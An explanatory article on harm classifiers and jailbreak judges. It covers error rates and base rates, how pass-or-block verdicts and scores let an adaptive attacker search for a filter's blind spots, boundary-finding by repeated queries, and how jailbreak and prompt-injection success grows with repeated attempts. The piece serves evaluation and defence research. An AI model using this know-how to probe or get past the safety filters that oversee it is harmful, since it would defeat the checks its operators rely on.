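# Harmfulness classifiers under adaptive attack

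## What a harm classifier does

A harm classifier automatically labels or scores text as harmful or harmless. Companies that offer AI chatbots use harm classifiers to block dangerous requests to the language model and dangerous replies from it. Researchers also use them to judge whether attempts to get past those safeguards have worked, because a single experiment produces thousands of replies, too many to read by hand. Classifiers make some mistakes in both uses, and an attacker who sees their verdicts, even if only as refusals on the screen, can use them to improve the next attempt. A classifier's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the protection it gives.

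### From text to verdict

Llama Guard, which Meta published in December 2023, is one example of a harm classifier. Inan, Upasani and colleagues explain in *Llama Guard* (2023) that its input has four parts: a list of forbidden categories with a description of what each includes and excludes, an instruction to assess either the user's message or the chatbot's reply, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The classifier outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and follows "unsafe" with the categories that the text violates.

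Llama Guard is a language model, so it assigns a probability to every possible next word. The probability it assigns to "unsafe" as its first word can serve as a score between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier calls any text that scores above it harmful. A text that scores 0.6 is classified as harmful at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

The list of categories defines what counts as harmful. In the training data, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the category that an example violated and changed the example's label to "safe", to teach the model to apply only the rules it was given. Two classifiers can both work correctly and still disagree about a text, because their developers defined harm differently.

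Suppose a bakery runs a chatbot and wants to keep the recipe for its house loaf secret. For this bakery, text is "harmful" if it gives that recipe away. A customer asks how to bake a plain white loaf, and the chatbot answers with flour, water, salt, yeast and an oven temperature. The bakery's classifier scores this reply 0.8, above its threshold of 0.5, so it labels the reply harmful. This is an error, since anyone can find a recipe for a plain white loaf in a cookbook.

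### Trained classifiers, LLM judges and rubric graders

Llama Guard's developers made the classifier by fine-tuning a general language model on labelled examples. They collected 13,997 requests and replies and held back a quarter for testing. Other harm classifiers work as judges, scoring a reply afterwards to decide whether an attack worked. One widely used trained judge comes from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which also introduced a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours.

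An LLM judge involves no special training. The researcher hands a general language model the request, the reply and some written scoring instructions. StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues presented in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), pairs 313 forbidden requests with a judge of this type. The model first decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the judge computes

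$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. If the bakery's chatbot cheerfully agrees to reveal the secret and then produces waffle, the reply is not a refusal, but both ratings are at their minimum and the score is 0. A cruder judge that only searches for phrases of refusal would record a success. Souly and colleagues also released a small trained version of their judge, which learned from about 15,000 replies that the LLM judge had labelled, so any systematic mistake of the LLM judge could have passed into its offspring.

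A rubric grader counts how many listed technical details a reply contains. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used one to measure how much their attackers had extracted. (StrongREJECT's documentation calls its written scoring instructions a "rubric", but in the terms used here its judge is an LLM judge.) The bakery could list twelve details of the house loaf, such as the blend of flours and the proving time, and give a reply one point for each. The score is a finer measure than a yes or no, but a reply containing the recipe for the plain white loaf could wrongly earn a point or two for an oven temperature that the recipes share.

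### One model, three jobs

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) notes that the same models are used in offline benchmarking, automated red-teaming and online guardrails. Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to break a safeguard in order to improve or measure it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a systematic search for vulnerabilities by dedicated people or teams. When software does the searching, it needs a measure of which attempts came closest to succeeding, and a harm classifier can supply one. For instance, *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that is rewarded during training for raising a rubric score.

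A classifier may work as a filter that blocks requests or replies in a running system, as a judge in an evaluation, or as the signal that guides a search. The same mistake has different consequences in each role.

When the filter makes this mistake, it withholds one recipe from one customer. The customer is annoyed and may complain, which alerts the bakery to the mistake.

In an evaluation, the bakery hires testers to make the chatbot leak, so no customer sees the judge's mistake. When the judge counts the white loaf recipe as a leak, the testers' report overstates the danger. If one method of attack tends to produce plain recipes and another does not, the report also ranks the methods wrongly, and the bakery may spend money fixing a weakness that does not exist.

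A classifier's error does more damage in an automated search, where a tester makes thousands of attempts and keeps the ones whose replies score highest. Once the tester finds that the white loaf scores 0.8, it will tend to produce more white loaves. The error then steers all the later attempts, and the search can end with an excellent score without having extracted the secret. Mazeika and colleagues warned that several earlier studies had evaluated attacks on the same metric the attacks had optimised, which can lead to "substantial gaming". To prevent this, they used a held-out judge that the attack could not optimise against.

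The opposite mistake, a low score for a harmful reply, follows the same pattern. Suppose a reply gives away the whole recipe but scores 0.2. The filter lets the reply through, the judge rates the leaky chatbot as secure, and the automated tester discards an attack that worked. The low score doesn't mislead a rival baker who reads the reply on the screen. The rival now has the recipe and knows that replies of this sort get through.

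### Errors, thresholds and base rates

A classifier's false positives are the harmless texts it labels harmful, since "positive" here means "labelled harmful". Its false negatives, or misses, are the harmful texts it labels harmless. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier labels harmful, and precision is the share of texts labelled harmful that really are. The base rate is the share of all texts the classifier receives that are harmful, and it affects precision more than most people expect.

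Take a filter that receives 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 500 exchanges, and 90 of those are among the 100.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 410 | 999,490 | 999,900 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is 90 out of 500, or 18%, so 82% of the exchanges the filter blocks are harmless. Yet it flags only 410 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges, about 0.04%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 99.96%. A filter that never flagged anything would make only 100 mistakes instead of 420 and reach 99.99%, so accuracy is an unreliable measure when harm is rare.

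The general relation follows from Bayes' theorem. With base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$ (the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags),

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

When $b$ is tiny, the term with $f$ dominates the denominator. On a test set in which half the texts are harmful, the same filter, with the same $r$ and $f$, has a precision of 99.95% instead of 18%. If developers report only the second figure, their arithmetic is right, but an operator learns almost nothing about what share of the flags will be correct in live traffic.

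Computer security researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then considers a small computer network with a couple of intrusions a day. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He expected that a security officer who kept getting false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms. He admits that his intrusion figures are assumptions, but his conclusion that false alarms limit a detector's performance holds for any rare event.

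A base rate of one in 10,000 is also realistic for at least one kind of sensitive text. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an initial estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate can't be assumed to apply to requests for dangerous help, whose frequency varies by topic and is harder to know. When the rate is uncertain, it makes sense to report precision for a range of rates, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends. In its hypothetical example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. Precision is 47.6% when one interaction in a hundred is an attack and 8.3% when one in a thousand is. At the lower rate, cutting wrongful interference to 0.1% raises precision to 47.4%.

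The threshold lets an operator trade one kind of error for the other. With a lower threshold, the filter in the table might catch 97 of the 100 harmful exchanges and flag 4,000 exchanges in all (these numbers are invented but plausible). Recall would rise to 97% and precision would fall to about 2.4%. No threshold can eliminate both kinds of error if the scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap.

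The number of replies that a judge labels harmful equals the true number multiplied by recall and divided by precision, so both determine how far a reported result departs from the truth. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges on 596 replies that three people had each labelled. The trained HarmBench judge had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three LLM judges had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but recalls of 0.65, 0.17 and 0.06. For every 100 truly harmful replies, the trained judge would therefore report about 117, and the LLM judges about 80, 19 and 7. The comparison does not settle which type of judge is better, because the LLM judges were small open models with a prompt that Gao had not tuned, and the replies came from the trained judge's own validation set. It does show that switching judges can change a result more than tenfold on the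 same replies.

It also shows why a decent judge may make a poor filter. Gao's figures imply that about 45% of the replies were harmful and that the trained judge flagged roughly 16% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates on the million exchanges in the table, it would flag about 160,000 harmless exchanges while catching 97 harmful ones. In practice it would probably flag fewer harmless exchanges, because the harmless replies in Gao's set were answers to harmful requests, which are harder to distinguish from harmful replies than ordinary chat is.

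### Fixed tests and adaptive adversaries

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice with a long technical project needs reliable answers to many questions.

Attacks are usually measured by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides that the attack worked. ASR can depend almost entirely on the choice of judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried one family of attacks with 50 requests on each of three models. ASR was 96.0% when the judge only checked that the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals, and 2.7% when an LLM judge followed StrongREJECT's instructions. They note that disagreement alone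 does not prove which judge erred, but when they read 50 of the replies, they found that 31 only restated the request.

Most of these figures come from fixed tests, in which the classifier runs once over a collection of texts that people have labeled. The result is an average over that collection, and it applies to other text only as far as that text resembles the collection. Text can differ from the collection even when nobody is attacking the classifier. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on its developers' own test requests, using a measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds, where 1 is perfect, but it scored 0.626 on ToxicChat, an outside collection of exchanges between users and chatbots. Some of that drop may reflect a different policy and a different base rate of harmful text, but those differences matter because a live system has its own policy and base rate too.

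An adaptive adversary knows about the defence and uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one. Such an attacker deliberately submits text that differs from the test examples. For a harmful text $x$, let $e(x) = 1$ if the classifier misses it and $e(x) = 0$ if the classifier catches it. A fixed test estimates the average of $e(x)$ over a collection chosen without regard to this classifier's mistakes. The adversary needs only one $x$ with $e(x) = 1$ that still contains the wanted help, and can keep searching for it.

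Suppose two classifiers each catch 990 of 1,000 harmful test texts, a recall of 99%. The first classifier's ten misses have nothing in common, but the second's all share a feature that an outsider can recognise and reproduce. A fixed test gives both the same score. If an adversary notices the feature and adds it to every text, the second classifier's recall may fall close to zero.

The best of the four trained judges that Eiras and colleagues examined missed 2% of harmful replies in an ordinary test, and 100% after the replies were altered to fool the judge while keeping their harmful content. These alterations were fixed in advance. In a fully adaptive test, the tester also sees the results and revises the attack. The test should record whether the tester got through and how much effort it took. This outcome depends heavily on whether the tester could see only that a message was blocked,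 the numerical score behind the verdict, or the inner workings of the classifier.

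## How a verdict can guide an attacker's search

In an automated search against a chatbot, a program submits an attempt, the chatbot answers, and a classifier scores the answer. The program keeps the attempt with the best score so far and varies it to produce the next one.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of LLM judges, sorts attacks by how closely their search follows the judge's score. In some attacks, the researcher uses the judge only at the end, to count successes. In others, the program collects many replies, up to 10,000 per request in this audit, and keeps the one the judge rates most harmful. In the attacks that follow the score most closely, the optimisation uses it to determine each adjustment. (The audit is inconsistent about one method, which it places in the group without judge feedback but describes as refining attempts using a judge's feedback.) The more closely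 a search follows a judge, the more room there is for judge exploitation, a rise in the score that comes from the judge's errors and not from more harm.

### The attacker's judge and the defender's filter

An attacker can get feedback from two easily confused classifiers. The attacker's own judge reads the chatbot's reply and estimates whether it contains the help the attacker wanted. The defender's filter belongs to the company that runs the chatbot, and an outsider usually learns only whether it blocked the exchange.

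A rival baker who wants the recipe for the bakery's house loaf could judge replies using a language model with scoring instructions, or using their own knowledge of bread. If the bakery's filter blocks a reply, the rival has nothing to score and can't tell whether the withheld text was the secret recipe or one for a plain white loaf. If the filter lets a reply through, the rival can score it as finely as they like, but they learn little from the pass itself, because a polite refusal or a note about opening hours would also pass.

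The attacker needs signals from both the filter and their own judge, and a weakness in either signal slows the search. If the attacker looked only for text that passes the filter, the search would drift towards harmless chat. With only the judge, the attacker would have no guidance while the filter blocked everything.

An attacker's way of judging answers is often less reliable than the defender's. In the bug-bounty programme that Sharma and colleagues ran for their filters, red-teamers learned which of their ten submitted answers had reached half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. They did not learn the scores, and for most of the programme they had one retry. Sharma and colleagues considered this generous, because a typical real-world user would lack the expertise to tell a good technical answer from a bad one. That seems right for novices but is less reassuring about specialists,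 who can check answers themselves.

### Gradients, scores and yes/no verdicts

Feedback from a classifier comes in three grades, which require different access.

| Feedback | What the attacker learns from one attempt | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How the score would respond to a small change in any part of the input | The classifier's weights |
| Numerical score | How far the text is from the threshold | An interface that returns the score |
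| Yes/no verdict | Which side of the threshold the text is on | An ordinary account |

The bakery's filter has a threshold of 0.5, so it blocks both a reply that scores 0.79 and one that scores 0.51. A rival with an ordinary account sees only that both were blocked, but a rival who can see the scores knows that the second reply nearly passed and will build on it. With gradients, the rival could also estimate which changes would lower the score further before trying any of them. The estimate is rough for text, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes and words can only be replaced whole.

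Anyone can download an open classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard and compute its gradients. Those gradients help an attacker against the bakery's filter only to the extent that the two classifiers make the same mistakes.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tested how much richer feedback helps an attacker by running attacks on seven language models and varying what the attacker could see. Attackers needed about a thousand queries to succeed when they saw only the text of the answers, about a hundred when they also saw the probabilities behind each word, and a few dozen with the model's written-out reasoning. For attacks that adapted to earlier answers, the number of queries needed was close to inversely proportional to the estimated information per answer, so doubling the information roughly halved the queries. Attacks that ignored earlier answers showed no such relation.

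These figures measure how much a chatbot's own replies reveal, so they apply to a separate filter only by analogy. For jailbreaks, Kaneko and Baldwin counted an attack as successful whenever a safety classifier flagged the reply in any category, so some of those successes may be false positives. Their theory is less sound than their measurements. They claim that an attacker who wants to settle a question with error probability $\varepsilon$, and gets at most $I$ bits per query, needs at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$ queries. But if one answer settled a yes/no question completely, a single query would be enough for any $\varepsilon$, while the formula gives a minimum of about ten for $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

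### How much a yes/no verdict can carry

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer is much likelier than the other, the attacker could mostly have guessed it and learns less. Let $p$ be the probability, as the attacker sees it before the attempt, that a text will pass the filter. On average the verdict then carries at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

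bits. This comes to 1 bit when half of the attempts pass, 0.47 when one in ten does, 0.081 at one in a hundred and 0.011 at one in a thousand. It takes about 88 verdicts from the strictest of these filters to match a single verdict from the most lenient. The information is also unevenly spread. At one in a thousand, a block yields 0.0014 bits because the attacker expected it, while a pass yields about 10.

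A strong filter therefore slows a search but doesn't end it, because the verdict's entropy $H(p)$ reaches zero only when the attacker is already certain of the verdict. A filter that blocked everything would create that certainty, but it would be useless.

That argument assumes the attacker keeps sending the kind of text that nearly always fails. But $p$ depends on the text, and the attacker chooses the text. A filter that blocks 999 in 1,000 clumsy attempts still passes almost all ordinary conversation. Some texts between one that passes and one that fails have verdicts the attacker cannot predict, and for those $p$ is near one half.

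If 1,000 texts are arranged in a row so that the filter passes every text up to some point and blocks every text after it, an attacker can find that point in ten verdicts by always testing the middle of the remaining stretch. Each verdict rules out half of the remaining candidates. It carries close to one bit, the maximum for a pass-or-block verdict, because the attacker chose a text whose verdict was uncertain.

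A stricter filter therefore hinders an attacker who guesses blindly far more than one who chooses well. But the skilled attacker in this example has found only the filter's boundary, and has gained nothing else if every text that passes is harmless.

### Learning a boundary from labels alone

Research on spam filters asked what an adversary can learn from labels long before chatbots existed. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, imagined a spammer who can send any message to a test account and see whether the filter blocks it. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. Every change to the ideal advertisement makes it less persuasive, and a cost function $a(x)$ measures the loss for message $x$. Writing $c(x) = 0$ when the filter passes $x$, the spammer wants a message that achieves

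$$\min_{x:\,c(x)=0} a(x)$$

which is the lowest cost among all messages that pass. The spammer has no need to learn how the filter treats every other message.

The difficulty of this task depends on the type of classifier. A linear classifier adds up a weight for each feature of the message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. For features that vary continuously, Lowd and Meek proved that an adversary can get as close as desired to the smallest change that evades the classifier, and that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Most of the search is repeated halving, as in the row of 1,000 texts. For features that are simply present or absent, such as words, their method is guaranteed to find a message that evades the classifier with at most twice as many changes as necessary, provided every change counts equally. The attacker needs only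 a partial understanding of the filter for this. The guarantee holds even though working out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method for it.

Other classifiers resist this kind of search in principle. Suppose a filter passes exactly two messages, and the spammer knows only the less useful one. Every wrong guess at the other returns "blocked", which gives no hint of what the better message is. The spammer can only keep guessing, and the number of possible messages doubles with each added feature. Lowd and Meek used this example to show that classifiers built from arbitrary logical formulas are not learnable in their sense.

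Lowd and Meek then tested the theory on two linear filters they had trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. In over half of the successful runs, the simulated spammer found a message that needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and no run exceeded the minimum by more than 50%. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the spammer could use, and the longest run took nearly 6.5 million. The search never started in 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other, and the other figures exclude those runs. Lowd and Meek had designed the method to be easy to analyse, and they expected that a spammer with knowledge of the field would need far fewer queries.

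Two of these lessons apply to chatbot filters. Labels alone can be enough to guide a search, as the UK AI Security Institute reported for modern filters in 2026, and an attacker can succeed without reconstructing the classifier. The guarantees don't apply, because a filter built on a language model is not linear in any list of features that an outsider could write down. This should give defenders little reassurance, since the hard example shows only that some classifiers are hard to search, and nobody has shown that real filters are among them.

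Unlike a spammer, who writes the message that the filter reads and knows what it says, someone attacking a chatbot writes only the request. A filter on replies therefore judges text that the attacker influences but doesn't control. The attacker must also check that the reply still gives the help they wanted, which again requires a judge. The theory also assumes that the filter never changes and that the test account stays open however many messages arrive. Lowd and Meek asked whether knowledge of a frequently retrained filter would be "of any use tomorrow", and left the question open.

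### The reused test set

Statisticians face a related problem, even without an adversary. A researcher building a predictive model sets aside some data, called a holdout, to test the model on examples not used to build it. The first test is valid, but if the researcher changes the model in response to the result and tests again, the model begins to fit chance patterns in the holdout. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) point to Kaggle's prediction competitions, where entrants receive a score for each submission and can revise their models in response. Scores on the reused test set were often noticeably better than scores on a final set the organisers had held back.

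*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), from the same group, demonstrated the effect with pure noise. The simulated data had 10,000 attributes and labels drawn by coin flip, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. An imaginary analyst, acting in good faith, applied a reasonable check by keeping only attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and the holdout, then combined 500 of them. The resulting model's accuracy was over 63% on the holdout but 50% on fresh data.

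An attacker who revises attempts after each verdict is like this analyst, and the classifier's errors are like chance patterns in the holdout data. Dwork and colleagues also limit the probability that the analyst is misled. Suppose that any analysis chosen in advance has probability $\beta$ of giving a misleading result. After $k$ bits of answers, there are at most $2^k$ possible histories, and each leads to one next analysis, so the probability that the next analysis misleads is at most $2^k\beta$. If $\beta$ is one in a million, this limit rises to about one in a thousand after ten yes/no answers. After twenty, it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

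The limit is much tighter when one of the two verdicts is rare. A record of 1,000 verdicts with at most one "fail" can take only 1,001 forms, compared with $2^{1000}$ if any number of them could be "fail". This is about 10 bits, close to the 11 bits that $H(p)$ allows for 1,000 verdicts at a pass rate of one in a thousand. Dwork and colleagues used this observation to build a validation method that stops answering the analyst after a fixed number of failures.

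This is a guarantee for strict filters only if passes are rare and the filter's mistakes are a random draw about which the attacker knows nothing beforehand. Under those conditions, if every plan fixed in advance had a one-in-a-million chance of getting through, an attacker who had seen 1,000 verdicts with at most one pass among them would still have at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance. But real classifiers have mistakes in common, and an attacker may have studied a similar one. The attacker can also get more passes by sending texts close to the boundary.

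Coarse feedback only partly prevents competition entrants from overfitting to a leaderboard. The leaderboard proposed in *The Ladder* (2015) publishes a new score only when an entry clearly beats the best so far, and it withstood an attack that combined many random entries. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a better-chosen sequence of entries that still overfitted it, because the entrant could tell from each newly published score which change had helped. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found the method robust to any number of entries from a participant with a limited number of accounts, but vulnerable if a participant could open a new account for every entry. The operator of a filter likewise has difficulty telling one persistent attacker with many accounts from many ordinary customers.

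Dwork and colleagues also protect the holdout by adding random noise to some of its answers, and in their experiment this eliminated the false 63% accuracy. The remedy is hard to apply to a filter, which can only block or pass. An accuracy estimate that is off by 0.01 is still useful, but each random error in a filter either blocks a legitimate request or lets harmful content through.

### Training filters with the same loop

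Developers also run this kind of search to find a filter's misses before anyone else does. In an early example, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train one language model to write test cases for another, with a classifier supplying the reward. Developers can use every level of feedback, from gradients to verdicts, without the risk of having their accounts closed.

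Sharma and colleagues used automated red-teaming to produce training data for their filters. A language model without safety training received descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and generated new attacks on a target system. Language models then judged whether the target had answered without refusing and whether its reply was harmful. Attacks that passed both checks went into a pool of examples for later rounds, and the developers could also add them to the filters' training data.

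In the first results, many of the attacks that the judge marked as successful had not obtained an answer to the question. Filters trained on these attacks did worse in automated tests and blocked too many harmless requests, because they learned to block the same harmless content that the judge had mistaken for harmful answers.

Sharma and colleagues added a stricter check, counting an attack only if another language model found that the reply overlapped enough with an unguarded model's answer to the original question. An outside attacker who lacks the secret has no such reference answer. They also added nearly as many harmless questions about dangerous subjects as there were attacks, so that the filters would not learn to treat the subject itself as a sign of harm. When they used this material, the attacks and harmless questions together generally made up less than 2% of the training samples.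 Because the attacking model worked from descriptions of known techniques, its attacks were more likely to be variations on those techniques than something new.

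## How errors add up over repeated attempts

A search makes many attempts, and each one gives a classifier another chance to err. Suppose the classifier errs on a share $e$ of attempts, so that it handles any one attempt correctly with probability $1-e$. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one is no help in predicting the next, it handles all $N$ of them correctly with probability $(1-e)^N$. The chance of at least one error is therefore

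$$1-(1-e)^N$$

| Error rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If a classifier misses each harmful attempt independently with a small probability $e$, the chance that at least one attempt gets through reaches about 63% after $1/e$ attempts. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore means an attacker needs ten times as many attempts to reach the same chance, which may take little effort if a program makes them.

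### Apparent and real successes

Suppose the bakery's chatbot never reveals the recipe for the house loaf, and the testers' judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. After 100 attempts, there is a 63% chance that the testers will report a leak that never happened. The trained judge in Gao's comparison had a false positive rate of about 16%. At that rate, the chance of a false report would be 83% after ten attempts.

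These figures follow the usual convention that one flagged reply counts as a success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts this "OR" rule with an "AND" rule, under which a request counts as broken only if every attempt on it succeeds. Under the OR rule, false positives accumulate with repeated attempts, while misses matter less. A judge that misses 35% of harmful replies has about a 4% chance of missing three independent ones in a row. Under the AND rule, a single miss hides a jailbreak that works every time, and even a judge with a recall of 97.4% has a 23% chance of missing at least one of ten harmful replies.

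The filter errors that matter to an attacker are misses, because each one lets through a reply that is actually harmful. If the bakery's filter misses 1% of replies that contain the recipe, a rival who gets the chatbot to write 100 such replies has a 63% chance of receiving at least one. Here $N$ counts only replies that contain the recipe, so the rival needs more attempts if the chatbot usually refuses.

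An attacker who needs several answers has a harder task. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, 100 replies give a 63% chance of getting an answer to one question. With ten separate questions and 100 replies to each, the chance of getting all ten answers is $0.63^{10}$, or about 1%. With 500 replies per question, it rises to 94%. Needing many answers therefore hinders an attacker with a limited number of attempts, but does little to stop one who can keep trying.

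### When attempts are not independent

Let $e_i$ be the chance of an error on attempt $i$, given that the classifier made no error on any earlier attempt. The chance of at least one error in $N$ attempts is then exactly

$$1-(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_N)$$

whether or not the attempts are independent. The simpler formula assumes that every $e_i$ is the same. If $e_i$ falls as the attempts go on, the simple formula overstates the danger, and if $e_i$ rises, it understates it.

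Resending the same text makes $e_i$ fall. If a deterministic filter blocks a text once, it will block it every time, so sending it 100 times amounts to one attempt. Close variations of a text will probably get similar results.

Differences between requests have a similar effect on totals. Suppose a filter misses 2% of attempts on half of the requests in a test and catches every attempt on the other half. The average miss rate is 1%, and the simple formula predicts that 63% of requests will get through at least once in 100 attempts. The true figure is 43%, and it can never exceed 50%, however many attempts are made, because the filter always catches the other half. For any mixture of miss rates, at least as many requests stay unbroken as the average rate implies, because the function $(1-x)^N$ is convex and its average over different rates is therefore at least as large as its value at the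 average rate (Jensen's inequality).

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replaced the two groups with a continuous spread. They assumed that each request has its own chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$, the share of requests broken at least once is then approximately

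$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The ratio in front is a constant, so $\alpha$ sets the pace. Ten times as many attempts multiply the share of unbroken requests by $10^{-\alpha}$, and a small $\alpha$ means that many requests have a success chance close to zero. In one of their simulations Feng and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, which gives an average success rate of 9.1% per attempt. With the same 9.1% for every request, practically all would fall within 100 attempts. With the spread, about 74% do, and 89% after 1,000.

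Measured results show the same pattern. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that the chance of every attempt failing on a single problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average across problems fell much more slowly, as a power law. The data included 159 requests from HarmBench. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no long tail of nearly unbreakable requests, and its average did not follow a power law.

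Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points according to their abstract, or 1.25 according to their introduction, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method. They also found an attack method that did worse than another on a single attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single attempts can reverse. But a judge decides which attempts count as successes, and the formula extrapolates the judge's errors too. If the judge sometimes flags harmless replies to a request, that request will eventually count as broken even if the chatbot never truly answers it.

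Published tests of AI agents show how far repeated attempts can depart from independence. They measure prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, so they are only an analogy for a harm filter's misses. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers an earlier model, and VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without added safeguards. The last two columns below are calculations from those figures.

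| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If independent | Independent attempts with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% | 8.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% | 21 |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% | 11 |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% | 10 |

The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models, and the last two rows are approximate because the single-attempt rates are rounded. In every row, the success rate rose more slowly than it would have if the attempts were independent. For Opus 4.6, 200 attempts were about as likely to produce at least one success as eight independent attempts would have been. A likely reason is that some scenarios were easy to break and others nearly impossible.

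An adaptive adversary learns from earlier attempts, which makes $e_i$ rise. If, for illustration, the chance of success starts at 1% and grows by a modest one percentage point with every attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 90%, compared with 18% at a constant 1%. Once the attacker has found a feature that the filter consistently misses, $e_i$ may jump to nearly 1 and stay there. The simple formula tends to overestimate how often blind repetition succeeds on a varied set of requests, but it can badly underestimate how often an attacker who learns will succeed.

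### The *Coin Flip* audit

A judge's false positives may also cluster on certain requests or kinds of reply, and detecting this requires human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, by Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, is the largest study so far to check judges against human labels on replies obtained by attacks. The researchers put 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), using five attack methods grouped by how closely each follows a judge's score. They compared several judges with 6,642 labels from human raters.

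Accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from a coin flip, and it varied with the combination of attack and model. On requests with no attack, the accuracy of HarmBench's trained judge ranged from 45% on replies from Llama-3.1-8B to 58% on replies from Gemma-27B. Replies from smaller models were slightly harder to judge, and some requests were much harder than others.

A badly chosen threshold can cause poor accuracy, so Schwinn and colleagues also calculated the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful reply scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the judge JailJudge on replies from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so no threshold could have made the judge reliable on those replies.

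Using more judges didn't solve the problem. Schwinn and colleagues measured agreement as $1-H(p)$, where $p$ is the share of judges that call a reply harmful and $H$ is the entropy of a yes/no verdict. The measure is 1 when the judges are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. On several requests the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. Their average scores didn't clearly correlate with the human ratings either.

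The clearest evidence that judges share errors comes from testing each judge on only the replies that all the others got wrong. If the judges erred independently, each would be as accurate on those replies as on any others. Instead, judges with overall accuracies of 51% to 59% were right on only 17% to 30% of them. A majority vote among such judges will tend to confirm the mistakes they share, and stacked filters in a live system can have the same weakness.

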